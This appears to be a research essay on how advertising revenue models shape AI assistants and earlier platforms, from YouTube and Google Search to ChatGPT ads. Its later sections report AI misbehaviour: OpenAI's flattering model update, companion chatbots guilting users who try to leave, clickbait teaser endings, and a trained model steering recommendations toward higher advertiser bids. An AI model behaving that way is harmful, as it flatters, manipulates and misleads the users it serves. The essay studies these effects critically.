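The billing event affects how soon a host notices ads blindness. Under CPC, revenue falls as soon as people stop clicking. Under CPM, the host earns the same amount per impression until advertisers see the weaker results and lower their bids, so it can show too many ads for longer.

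*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, 2018) describes an experiment that measured how many people leave Pandora, an internet radio service, when it plays more ads. Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine groups that heard different numbers of ads for 21 months. The highest group heard more than twice as many ads as the lowest. Listening time fell in a nearly straight line as ads per hour rose. Over the full experiment, listeners were about three times as sensitive to ads as a one-month test would have shown. A host that saw a 2% loss after a month might therefore eventually see a 6% loss.

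Facebook is a counterexample. For years it has shown no ads to a random group of users, for its own tests. Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* used that group to measure how much ads bother people. The study offered users with and without ads money to give up Facebook. If ads bothered people, those who saw them should have accepted less. The median user wanted about $32 a month, with no significant difference between the groups, and the study was large enough to detect a difference of about 10%. Perhaps ads in a feed are easier to ignore than ads that interrupt music. ChatGPT's sponsored card is more like a feed ad in that respect, but an assistant that holds back half an answer might annoy people far more than the card does.

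In March 2026, about six weeks after the first ads ran, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads. Pandora's experience suggests that six weeks is too short to judge how the ads affect users.

Kaiser and Schulze looked for a slower effect in the visits ChatGPT sends to shops through its unpaid recommendations. OpenAI introduced ads country by country, and none ran in the European Union until two days after the data ended, so the EU could serve as a control group. They compared visits from ChatGPT with visits from Google's unpaid results at the same shop, from the same country and type of device, to filter out changes in the shop's general popularity. After ads arrived, unpaid visits from ChatGPT fell by an estimated 6% to 8%, and the remaining visitors bought at the same rate as before.

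That could mean people trusted the recommendations less or used ChatGPT less for shopping. It could also mean some clicked the ad instead of the free link, in which case OpenAI gained a paid click and lost nothing. The number of visits alone can't distinguish these explanations.

### Subscriptions and rivals

Losing a subscriber costs OpenAI far more than losing an ad viewer. According to Rijo, the working paper puts ad revenue at about $1 per free user per year and the cost of serving that user at about $5. A Plus subscription costs $20 a month, according to Contrary Research's *Artificial Influence*, or $240 a year. Suppose a change to the assistant raises ad revenue by 10%, or 10 cents per free user. If it also stops one in 2,400 free users from buying a year of Plus, the lost subscription revenue cancels the gain.

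Ads can also push people toward a subscription. On Pandora, the groups that heard more ads bought more ad-free subscriptions. A host with a paid plan may therefore benefit from making its free plan a little annoying, whether advertisers pay for impressions, clicks or conversions.

Three economic models from 2026 address where this balance lies, and each depends heavily on one assumption. Under the cutoff rule in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, an ad-free answer that raises the chance of a $240 subscription by 0.02 percentage points is worth 4.8 cents, so the host should turn down a 3-cent ad. If the answer raises that chance by only 0.01 points, it is worth 2.4 cents, and the host should show the ad.

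The result follows from the model's assumptions that only ad-free answers give people the experience that leads them to subscribe, and that answers with ads make them more likely to leave. In a simulation of 500 users, showing ads every time brought in more money early but left fewer users and subscribers, and removing the ads later didn't make up for the loss. If people got as much of that experience from an answer with an ad card below it, the case for leaving the card out would be much weaker.

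In the model, stronger rivals also lead a host to show fewer ads. One reason is that an ad earns nothing if the user has left for another assistant. The other is the model's added assumption that competition makes ad-free answers relatively more valuable in the long run. Competition could instead encourage ads. If the user will soon leave for a better rival whatever the host does, future visits are worth little and the host may as well show ads now.

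*Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim, 2026) finds that the host chooses the highest product quality with subscriptions alone, lower quality with a mix of subscriptions and ads, and the lowest with ads alone. A simplified example shows why. A host has one plan and two users, one who would pay $10 a month for each unit of quality and one who would pay only $2.

- Without ads, the host charges $10 per unit and serves only the first user. Raising quality from one unit to two brings in another $10.
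- With ads worth $15 a month per user, it pays to serve both, so the host has to charge the lower price of $2 per unit. Raising quality from one unit to two brings in only another $4.

If the improvement costs $6, the subscription host makes it and the ad-supported host doesn't. Users as a group may still be better off despite the lower quality, since one of them would otherwise have had no service. In the basic model, better ad targeting has the same effect as a higher ad price, so it also gives the host less reason to improve the product.

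This conclusion holds only if a better product doesn't make the ads more valuable. Suppose the improvement also raises ad revenue from $15 to $19 per user. It then brings in $4 from subscriptions and $8 from ads, more than the $10 it was worth without ads. Ichihashi and colleagues allow for this in an extension, where quality can rise with ad revenue. Quality can also rise in another extension, where each additional user costs money to serve. Both extensions seem to fit a chatbot better than the basic model does, since that model describes digital libraries, where extra users cost nothing.

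Ji and colleagues include a favorable link between quality and ad revenue in their main model. In one example, a full load of ads removes 60% of a service's usefulness. By their formulas, about 42% of users are better off than with subscriptions alone, a third are worse off, and a quarter get nothing useful either way. Without the link, nobody would be better off.

In the model, limiting ads can also be better for consumers than banning them. In a case where ads do more damage, capping them at 78% of the maximum leaves consumers as a group 18% better off than a ban would, and 55% better off than no limit. But if some people still get no useful service, reducing ads slightly from their unrestricted level makes consumers worse off, because it removes money that paid for the service.

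Two of the models differ mainly in whether better answers make ads more valuable, which depends partly on how advertisers pay. At a fixed CPM, a better answer doesn't increase what each ad earns. In the potluck example, clarifying questions double revenue per ad under CPC and quadruple it under CPA. Charging for clicks or sales therefore gives a host more reason to pay for quality. Neither model distinguishes helping users from pressuring them, though.

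### What companies have promised

A company can also decline to act on a reward. If OpenAI keeps its pledge not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, it won't train or select models to make conversations longer for the sake of length. That addresses the clearest temptation under CPM, but the pledge doesn't cover the number of conversations, the share of turns that can carry an ad, or the number of clicks and sales.

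OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published before the company sold ads, said OpenAI cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It also said OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits may well be a sign of usefulness, but each one also brings new ad impressions.

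In a January column, Advisor Perspectives (2026) judged the pledge on time spent harder to keep than OpenAI's other promises about ads. OpenAI's February announcement of the ads' launch referred to its January principles but didn't repeat that pledge. The announcement's closing list of what "will always remain true" covers independent answers, private conversations and user control. OpenAI has given the pledge less prominence, though leaving it out doesn't amount to withdrawing it.

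OpenAI's promise about answers reads "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", followed by "Answers are optimized based on what's most helpful to you." The first sentence rules out selling a recommendation to Heirloom Groceries. Read narrowly, it would still allow OpenAI to prefer a version of ChatGPT that names more products in general, since no particular ad would have influenced the answer. The second sentence would forbid that preference if revenue were the only reason for it. It is harder to apply when two versions seem equally helpful and one earns more, or when OpenAI's measure of helpfulness doesn't account for what an answer left out.

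OpenAI also says it puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue, though it doesn't say how much revenue it would give up or how it measures trust. It promises that users will always have a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid tier, which limits how far it can push ads on them. But it doesn't promise to keep every paid tier free of ads, and Go, at $8 a month, already has them. Free users who turn ads off get fewer messages, so OpenAI can still gain by making the ad-free options less attractive.

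Anthropic has promised to keep ads out of Claude and gave its reasons in a February 2026 post, *Claude is a space to think*. Many conversations with Claude are personal or involve demanding work, where an ad would be out of place. Someone who mentions sleeping badly should get help finding the cause, but an assistant funded by ads would have a reason to look for something to sell them. Anthropic argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would reward the company for getting people to spend more time with Claude and return more often.

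Running no ads removes the rewards for impressions, clicks and commissions. Under a flat monthly fee, an unnecessary turn adds to Anthropic's costs but not its revenue. But Anthropic still needs subscribers to renew and has a reason to move them to larger plans, which usage limits can encourage. Developers who build on its models pay by the token, so their longer answers bring in more money. Anthropic also left room in the post to change its mind about ads, provided it explained why.

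Perplexity gave up ads for a related reason. Its executives told the Financial Times in February 2026 that ads could lead users to doubt its answers, which would be costly for a company whose subscribers pay for those answers. Dropping ads removes the same rewards as Anthropic's promise does, for as long as subscriptions bring in enough to replace the ad revenue.

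## What earlier platforms optimized for

OpenAI has sold ads in ChatGPT for less than a year, so there is little record yet of what it does when a promise becomes expensive to keep. Older ad-funded platforms have a longer record, and court cases and leaks have made some of their internal discussions public. Their engineers usually worked toward an internal measure that differed from what advertisers paid for:

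| Platform | Advertisers paid for | The platform tried to increase | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2011 | Ad clicks, then ads watched | Clicks on videos | Company accounts |
| YouTube, from 2012 | Ads watched | Watch time, later adjusted by surveys | Company accounts |
| Facebook, 2018 | Mostly impressions | Comments, reshares and reactions | Leaked documents |
| Twitter, 2023 | Several billing events | Predicted engagement | Outside audit |
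| Google Search, 2019 | Ad clicks | Disputed between teams | Emails and testimony |

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube changed how it charged advertisers before it changed how it recommended videos. Until May 2011, advertisers paid for Promoted Videos each time someone clicked on one. Google (2011) then announced that advertisers would pay only if the person also started to watch. By October, viewers could also skip half of the ads that play within other videos, four times the share in February. Google (2011) promoted a format in which advertisers paid only when a viewer chose to watch.

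When Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, the team was using machine learning to maximize clicks. Views surged, according to Business Insider, but people often hopped from one video to the next, partly because the recommendations were a poor match. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (March 2012) compared ranking recommendations by clicks to suggesting a TV show because many people had briefly flipped to the channel.

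Creators learned to exploit the algorithm. The "Reply Girls", whom WNYC Studios asked Goodrow about in an interview, did so with irrelevant videos. Goodrow has also given the example of someone who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match but keeps clicking on videos of fans talking about it in their bedrooms. Each disappointing video adds a click, so a system that counts clicks records it as a success.

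In 2012 YouTube began recommending videos that increased the time people spent watching, including on later videos in the same session. Views immediately fell by 20% while total watch time rose, according to a 2021 YouTube post by Goodrow, so the average view became more than 25% longer (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). Some creators responded by making shorter videos, hoping that more people would finish them, and others made longer ones. YouTube told both groups that these tactics could backfire.

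The new target suited YouTube's ad business in the long run, since longer sessions leave room for more ads. YouTube told creators that more watch time meant more revenue for them. But every view is a chance to show an ad before the video, so the 20% drop in views probably left YouTube with fewer chances to show ads at first. A company that cared only about that month's ad revenue might have kept the misleading thumbnails.

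In the fall of 2012, YouTube's chief executive, Salar Kamangar, set a goal of a billion hours of watch time a day by the end of 2016. People were then watching about 4 billion hours a month, or 130 million a day, so the goal required more than sevenfold growth. Efrati reports in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts* that the company told employees the target came ahead of revenue. YouTube reached the goal in 2016. Google (2017) explained that watch time was a better sign than views of whether people enjoyed a video.

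Nearly all of this comes from YouTube or its employees, and the company has not published the experiments behind it. It is good evidence that a new ranking target changed what people watched and weaker evidence about why YouTube chose that target, but it can't show whether people were better off. At a California trial in February 2026, a YouTube executive defended the billion-hour goal as a measure of user value, not addiction (Dinzeo, 2026, *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*). According to an interview transcript from StationLM, a California jury later found YouTube and Meta negligent for harming a teenager's mental health through addictive features, and YouTube planned to appeal.

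### Surveys and demotions

YouTube also came to see watch time as an imperfect measure. Goodrow described staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language or a recipe, though both counted equally as watch time.

YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most people never answer, so a model predicts their ratings, and YouTube tests the predictions against real ratings that it kept out of the training data. Arab News reported that YouTube used such predictions to promote videos that people would rank among the best they had watched recently. Fortune (2019) described a further measure, "quality watch time", though YouTube had not settled how it would work. Fortune also reported that such measures affect how YouTube pays its staff and builds its recommendation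 software.

Demoting bad content in recommendations doesn't always reduce viewing. In 2015 YouTube began demoting sensational tabloid videos. Over two and a half months, watch time rose by 0.5% compared with setting no limits. A 2019 policy demoted "borderline" videos, such as those claiming the moon landing was fake. In the United States, the policy cut the watch time these videos got from recommendations to non-subscribers by 70%.

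These demotions help answer the charge that platforms profit from whatever holds attention, but they may not have cost YouTube money. Many advertisers refuse to appear beside borderline videos, so each view of one is a lost chance to sell an ad. The 2012 change is a better example of YouTube accepting a short-term loss, because it could sell ads on clickbait.

YouTube's recent push into Shorts, its brief vertical videos, is harder to interpret. PPC Land reported in December 2025 that YouTube had given Shorts some of the home feed space previously used for longer videos. By then, an hour of watching Shorts in the United States earned as much as an hour of watching longer videos. A YouTube director attributed the growth of Shorts to viewer demand. That may be true, but with earnings equal, YouTube also no longer had an advertising reason to hold Shorts back.

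### Facebook and Twitter rank for reactions

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, and predicted that people would spend less time on the site. Facebook continued to charge advertisers mostly for impressions, so less time on the site could mean fewer ads to sell.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021 on internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee. Facebook's formula gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a simple reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment. A post with ten likes and two substantial, angry comments would score 70, while one with 60 likes and no comments would score 60. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshares, and some European political parties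 told the company they had made their posts more negative in response to the change. When staff proposed fixes, Zuckerberg was reluctant to adopt any that would noticeably reduce the new measure. The documents are strong evidence of what Facebook's researchers believed, but they don't show how much of the anger would have existed without the change.

An outside study of Twitter measured the effect of ranking more directly. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 users in the United States in February 2023. For each person, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, and they also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. The researchers had registered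 their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Each person rated tweets from both timelines rather than being randomly assigned to one, so differences between people can't explain the results.

The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the newest ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary:

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
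| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet the algorithm picked would be angrier than about 68% of the newest tweets (a difference of 0.47) but more welcome than only about 52% of them (a difference of 0.06). The algorithm's picks were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (both +0.24), and they made readers feel worse about that side (−0.17).

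Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm ranked tweets than when the newest came first. The algorithm predicted actions such as replying to a tweet, retweeting it or staying on it for at least two minutes, all of which people can do with a tweet they would rather not have seen. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, because a platform needs them to come back. Readers did feel slightly happier (+0.12), but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

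The researchers then reranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mainly by removing tweets from the other political side. The share of tweets attacking that side hardly changed. A platform that ranks posts by what people say they want instead of by engagement may therefore show them less anger but also fewer opposing views.

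The audit covers a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues cite a longer experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on how people felt about the other political side. The audit also excluded ads, which Twitter sold by impression, video view and engagement, among other ways. Its results therefore show what Twitter's ranking target rewarded but can't be linked to any one way of pricing ads.

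### Google's argument over the number of searches

Google Search charges advertisers mainly by the click, and more searches give it more places to show ads. Benedict Gomes, who ran search in 2019, agreed in testimony that more queries mean more revenue (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). Emails from the US government's antitrust case against Google show what happened when queries grew more slowly than the company had forecast.

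On February 5, 2019, Jerry Dischler of the ads team declared a "code yellow", Google's term for an urgent problem, over search revenue. The announcement, forwarded in *CONFIDENTIAL* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019), listed three causes, starting with slow query growth, followed by late launches of new ad features and weak spending in a few industries. Dischler asked for someone from the search and Chrome teams to investigate the missing queries. The same message noted that Google prided itself on not asking its teams to worry about revenue.

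The search team had already been arguing about this for several days in *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, Fox and Thakur, 2019). Nick Fox, the head of product for search, compared Google to a factory whose revenue is price times quantity. The ads team was responsible for price and the search team for quantity. He thought the ads team was frustrated because search wasn't doing enough to increase quantity.

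Shashi Thakur, who led much of the search engineering, compared search to a mall. If shoppers quickly find what they need, they look at fewer products and may buy less on that visit, but they come back more often. The company was considering a goal of increasing commercial queries by 2% in 2019, and Thakur pointed out that more efficient searches could reduce them. On February 4, Thakur reported that another executive, afraid of a leak to investors, had asked to remove the growth number from the company-wide goals. Thakur still wanted an internal goal for query growth. Fox suggested not counting changes that made searches more efficient, and Thakur replied that it was the same product and the same user.

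On February 6, Gomes wrote that the team was "getting too close to the money" and was more involved with ads than was good for the product. Gomes still thought it was good to aim for more queries and users, and was willing to help investigate lost queries but not lost revenue.

The code yellow ended after seven weeks, when Google had met its targets. Prabhakar Raghavan, who later replaced Gomes as head of search, credited the ads team's "heroic RPM engineering", which raised revenue per thousand queries. But queries remained weak, and he warned that the annual plan would need "drastic steps on the query side".

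Gomes was annoyed and drafted a reply, warning that the company could quickly get people to search more if it was willing to make the product worse for them. For example, it could turn off spelling correction so that people who mistyped had to search again. Gomes added that using queries to decide what to launch would have "a subtly bad effect" even if Google decided not to make such changes. A team that chose between versions of a chatbot by revenue would run the same risk. Gomes sent the draft to Fox and Thakur but testified that it probably never went to Raghavan.

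A dispute over Chrome that spring concerned a change to the browser's address bar that had made it easier to use but reduced the number of searches. Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, wrote that everyone agreed undoing the change would be worse for users. When Google undid it for a test group, some people complained on Reddit about what they took to be a bug. The Chrome team offered better search suggestions instead, which also increased searches.

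On May 3, Dischler (2019), in *Important SQV Update*, asked whether to reconsider. Google was short on queries and revenue, and another missed quarter would hurt the sales team and the stock price. Dischler asked colleagues "how badly do we want to hit our numbers this quarter?" and also suggested smaller changes, such as making the search box more prominent on Chrome's new tab page. The thread ends without a decision. Sabharwal had already conceded that, knowing what the team now knew, Chrome would probably have delayed the original improvement until other launches could offset the lost queries. Query counts had begun to affect when users would get improvements, even if Google never undid the change.

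The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023) quotes a Google spokesperson, Peter Schottenfels, as saying that free results "are not affected by our ads systems". The emails don't contradict this, since nobody in them proposes moving an advertiser up the free results. The dispute was over which features to launch and when, which Google's public statement doesn't cover. Pixel Envy's *Google Revenue Emergency Blurred Line Between Search, Ads* quotes an internal slide from April 2019 that described a "strong separation" between ads and search but also had the two teams "working together to recapture this commercial intent". It cautions that the slide doesn't necessarily point to anything nefarious.

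In court, Gomes said the draft was written out of annoyance, insisted that Google would never have done the harmful things it mentioned, and argued that the ads team also wanted to keep users long term. The two sides eventually agreed to count "semantic user needs" instead of queries. If someone searches for "costume" and then for "Halloween costume", Google counts two queries but one need. A better first page of results could therefore reduce queries without hurting the team's numbers.

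These documents were written at the time of the events, so they are better evidence of motives than a company blog post. But government lawyers chose them to support a case, and they show pressure on the search team more clearly than they show any decline in search results.

### How much carries over to an assistant

On these platforms, content followed the company's internal measures more closely than it followed how advertisers were billed. YouTube's recommendations changed when the ranking target did, ten months after the billing changed for Promoted Videos. Facebook changed its ranking without changing how it charged advertisers. Revenue mattered mostly because it influenced which measures managers cared about, as it did when Google's ads team asked for more queries. Knowing which numbers OpenAI uses to choose between versions of ChatGPT would therefore help more in predicting how it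 will change than knowing whether advertisers pay by the click or the impression.

The comparison with feeds is weaker in one respect, which is who writes the content. YouTube can recommend a misleading Wimbledon video only if someone has made one, and creators need time to learn what the ranking rewards. An assistant writes its own replies. If training rewards teasing endings, the assistant can produce one for any subject and any user as soon as the new version is released. The developer can also remove the habit in the next version, without persuading thousands of creators to stop.

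People also open a feed and an assistant for different reasons. Someone scrolling through videos often has no task to finish, so another ten minutes may be just what they wanted. The potluck planner is done once the menu is ready. An extra turn could mean that the planner is interested or that the first answer was bad, just as a second search can mean that the first one failed. Google Search is therefore a closer precedent than YouTube for chats with a task, though a feed is probably closer for someone who talks to an assistant for company.

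Google's solution would work only partly in a chatbot. If a host counted needs instead of turns, it would have no reason to prefer the longer conversation, because the brief assistant meets one need in four turns and the prolonging assistant meets the same need in eight. But the topic-adding assistant would get credit for the menu, the drinks and the tableware, even if the planner had asked only about the menu.

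At the trial, a government lawyer asked Gomes whether tasks that took only one or two queries accounted for 78% of Google's revenue. Gomes didn't know, and the court didn't display the internal presentation behind the question. If the figure is right, it might simply be because most tasks are short, but it also fits the potluck example under payment per click, where a new topic earns more than a longer discussion of the old one.

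Satisfaction surveys may also work less well for assistants. Someone who has watched a video knows whether they enjoyed it, but the planner rating a menu can't easily account for the cheaper recipe that the assistant left out. YouTube uses its predicted ratings to choose among existing videos, whereas a developer that trained an assistant on such ratings could teach it to write whatever people rate highly, including flattery.

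## Evidence from assistants

In April 2025 OpenAI added users' ratings to ChatGPT's training, and the resulting update was so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. A company could similarly change an assistant by training it on whatever brings in money. It could also release whichever version earns more in product tests, edit the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) to raise revenue, or let advertisers' bids affect the wording of answers.

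Companies have changed real assistants through training and product tests, and OpenAI probably changed ChatGPT through its system prompt too. No public evidence shows that ad revenue motivated any of these changes. Bids that alter an assistant's wording have mostly appeared in simulations.

### Training on ratings and replies

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with its April model update. OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning, which means it rates their answers using several reward signals and trains the models to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and how OpenAI weights them shapes the model's behavior. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something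 went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them.

The update included other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked good by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The new version endorsed people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

ChatGPT had no ads then, so this was not an effect of advertising. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed only the ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed. But the model did learn a habit that OpenAI's guidelines discouraged, from signals that each seemed reasonable. A reward for longer conversations could similarly have side effects.

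Chai Research, whose app offers chatbot friends and fictional characters, has used such a reward. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe the system:

1. Chai collected 50 million partial conversations and recorded what each user did after the chatbot's last message.
2. It trained a small scoring model to predict, for example, whether a message would get a reply.
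3. The chatbot then drafted four versions of each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

The team used the scores only to choose among the chatbot's drafts, so the chatbot itself did not change. They saw this as a first step toward training the chatbot on the scores directly.

In a 30-day test, Chai gave separate groups of new users one of three scoring models or none. The table shows the change compared with no scoring model:

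| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Share of users who came back on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will reply | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different message | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three, predicting replies produced the longest conversations but brought back the fewest people. Each retention figure is uncertain by about 4.5 points, so the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably real.

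Suppose a host charges by the impression, the number of ads is proportional to the number of turns, and everyone who comes back on day 30 has one conversation. On that day, the host would show 39% more ads with the model that predicts replies (1.236 × 1.121), 29% more with the one that predicts satisfaction with the message, and 52% more with the combined model. A host that looked only at conversation length would choose the model that predicts replies.

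Chai usually tested a new scoring model for about twelve hours and measured conversation length. Only models that beat the previous best went on to a retention test. A model that made conversations 3.6% longer would probably have failed the first test, even though it was about twice as good at bringing people back as the model that predicted replies.

These were live tests with real users, so they are good evidence that a company can lengthen conversations by rewarding replies. They aren't evidence about advertising, because the scores did not include ad revenue and Chai did not compare users who saw ads with users who didn't.

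Data from Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot, show a similar trade-off. According to *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), the 10% of users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions than average, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter sessions than average. This may only mean that different people use chatbots differently, and not that long sessions drove users away.

### Product tests that choose the version

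Before OpenAI releases an update, it gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and their usage patterns. In April 2025, the users who tried a flattering version seemed to like it, and OpenAI's other tests generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery. It released the update on the strength of the user data and test results, and later called that the wrong decision.

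In this well-documented case, a company released a worse assistant because a test favored it. Ads could change ChatGPT by this route only if revenue influenced the choice in the same way. OpenAI doesn't mention revenue among the measures it compares, but usage patterns could stand in for it, since heavier use usually means more impressions. OpenAI did not say how much usage counted in its April decision. It did say it would now block a release over concerns about the model's behavior even if test results looked good.

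Outsiders can usually see only the finished product. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when someone tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Two people checked each reply for tactics such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or hints that the user would miss something.

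| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried ads |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average is 37.4% without Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and about 31% with it. The three apps with ads average 43%, compared with 29% for the two without, Replika and Character.ai. That difference means little with so few apps, especially since Chai carried ads and had the lowest rate of the five. All five sold premium features, so even the apps without ads had a reason to keep people using them.

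The audit can't show how the behavior arose either. A company may have trained its model to retain users or kept whichever version held them longest. The behavior may also come from the characters, since the researchers picked popular ones at random on three of the apps, and users write the characters on Character.ai.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot then sent one of six replies. People who got a polite farewell went on to send an average of 0.23 messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who read "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Those who got a needy reply ("I exist solely for you, remember?") sent 0.93 messages.

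People stayed out of curiosity or, with the pushier replies, anger, rather than enjoyment. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it to others, and the needy and coercive replies had the strongest effects.

The effect on ad revenue would be modest, because most people leave without saying goodbye (only 11.5% of conversations on Flourish included a farewell). If the "one more thing" message added 3.4 turns to each conversation with a farewell, the average conversation would grow by about 0.4 turns. At the rates in the potluck example, where four extra turns bring one extra ad, a host would gain about 0.3 cents in ad revenue per conversation and spend 0.08 cents on serving the extra turns. The host keeps 2.2 cents per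 conversation with the brief assistant, so it would be worse off if the message made people come back more than about 9% less often.

### System prompts and teaser endings

In March 2026, Twitter users complained that ChatGPT had begun to end its answers like clickbait, hinting at something interesting it would explain if they asked. On March 16, an entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that "reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses". The entry's examples of this phrasing included "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…".

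The timing looked suspicious because OpenAI had begun selling ads by the impression five weeks earlier. The release note contained no explanation of where the phrasing came from.

Some people on Twitter blamed reinforcement learning for the teasers. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a personal post by someone about to join the safety lab Apollo Research, tested that theory by running models without a system prompt. The question "How can I rake my yard?" had often produced teasers on ChatGPT, but it produced none in 450 runs across several GPT-5 models. The writer then asked eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a random selection of ordinary questions. None of the 864 answers ended in a teaser, although the grading model wrongly flagged three.

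A habit learned in training should appear wherever the model runs, while a system prompt affects only the product that uses it. If ChatGPT's models had learned to write teasers for questions like the one about raking, some should have appeared in 450 attempts. None did, so the true rate without a system prompt is probably below 0.7%. According to the post, teasers also seemed to appear in several models on ChatGPT at once and then disappear from all of them. The writer could still get one on March 16 but not on March 17. One edit to a shared system prompt would explain this more easily than retraining several models at the same time.

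The speed of the fix is weaker evidence, because OpenAI can also change models quickly. It replaced the flattering GPT-4o with an earlier version in about a day. The models in the test may have differed from ChatGPT's in more than the system prompt. Training could also have made them prone to write teasers with even slight encouragement from a prompt, as the post acknowledges. A better test would give the same models ChatGPT's old system prompt and see whether the teasers came back.

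None of this reveals a motive. Someone at OpenAI may have wanted more ad impressions, or may have asked for livelier endings or more useful suggestions, and the models may have overdone it. OpenAI has reasons to encourage use even where it sells no ads, since people who use a subscription often are more likely to keep it. In August 2026, for example, it gave eligible paid users suggestions on the ChatGPT homepage based on their past conversations. Internal messages about why OpenAI changed the old prompt might settle the question, but the prompt's exact wording wouldn't.

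OpenAI removed the teasers while it was still selling ads by the impression, giving up any extra turns they produced. It later promised in a release note that GPT-5.5 Instant would ask fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. Both changes are some evidence against the idea that OpenAI was using the ends of its answers to sell more ads. But a company that expected annoyed users to leave would make the same changes, so they don't rule out revenue as a motive.

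In the test, GPT-5.3 made ordinary offers to do more work, such as the shopping list for the potluck planner, in 19% of its answers. Three Claude models made them in 16% to 18%, even though Claude carries no ads. The models had no system prompt, so they must have learned to make these offers in training. The similar rates suggest that advertising isn't needed to explain them.

### Bids that change the answer

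OpenAI sells ChatGPT's ads as cards separate from the answer. As of May 2026, Anthropic had also ruled out unsolicited product placements in Claude's answers, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Meta's official pages did not disclose whether companies could pay for a place in Meta AI's answers.

Researchers have designed systems that drop this separation. *LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Alibaba, which owns Taobao. The model receives the user's question and profile along with 100 ads and their bids, then writes an answer that includes some of the ads. An advertiser pays its bid when someone clicks its ad.

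To train the model, the team had it write five answers to each question and scored each one:

score = the sum of (bid × predicted click rate) over the ads in the answer − penalties for too many ads or bad formatting

Training then made the model more likely to write answers like the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer recommends a hotel that bids 90 and has a 20% chance of a click, while another recommends a hostel that bids 30 and has a 50% chance. The first scores 18 and the second scores 15, so the model learns to recommend the hotel, even though more users would click on the hostel.

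The team repeated the process several times, updating its click predictions with new data each round. Before training, raising an ad's bid had no meaningful effect on how many clicks it got. After three rounds, higher bids consistently brought more clicks.

In simulations with CPC pricing, Zhao and colleagues' method earned 60% more per question than the best earlier method. Its answers contained 27% fewer ads (2.44 instead of 3.33), but the click rate was 37% higher and the average price per click was 59% higher, so most of the gain came from getting clicks for advertisers that bid more. At a fixed price per impression, the drop in ads would have cut revenue by 27%.

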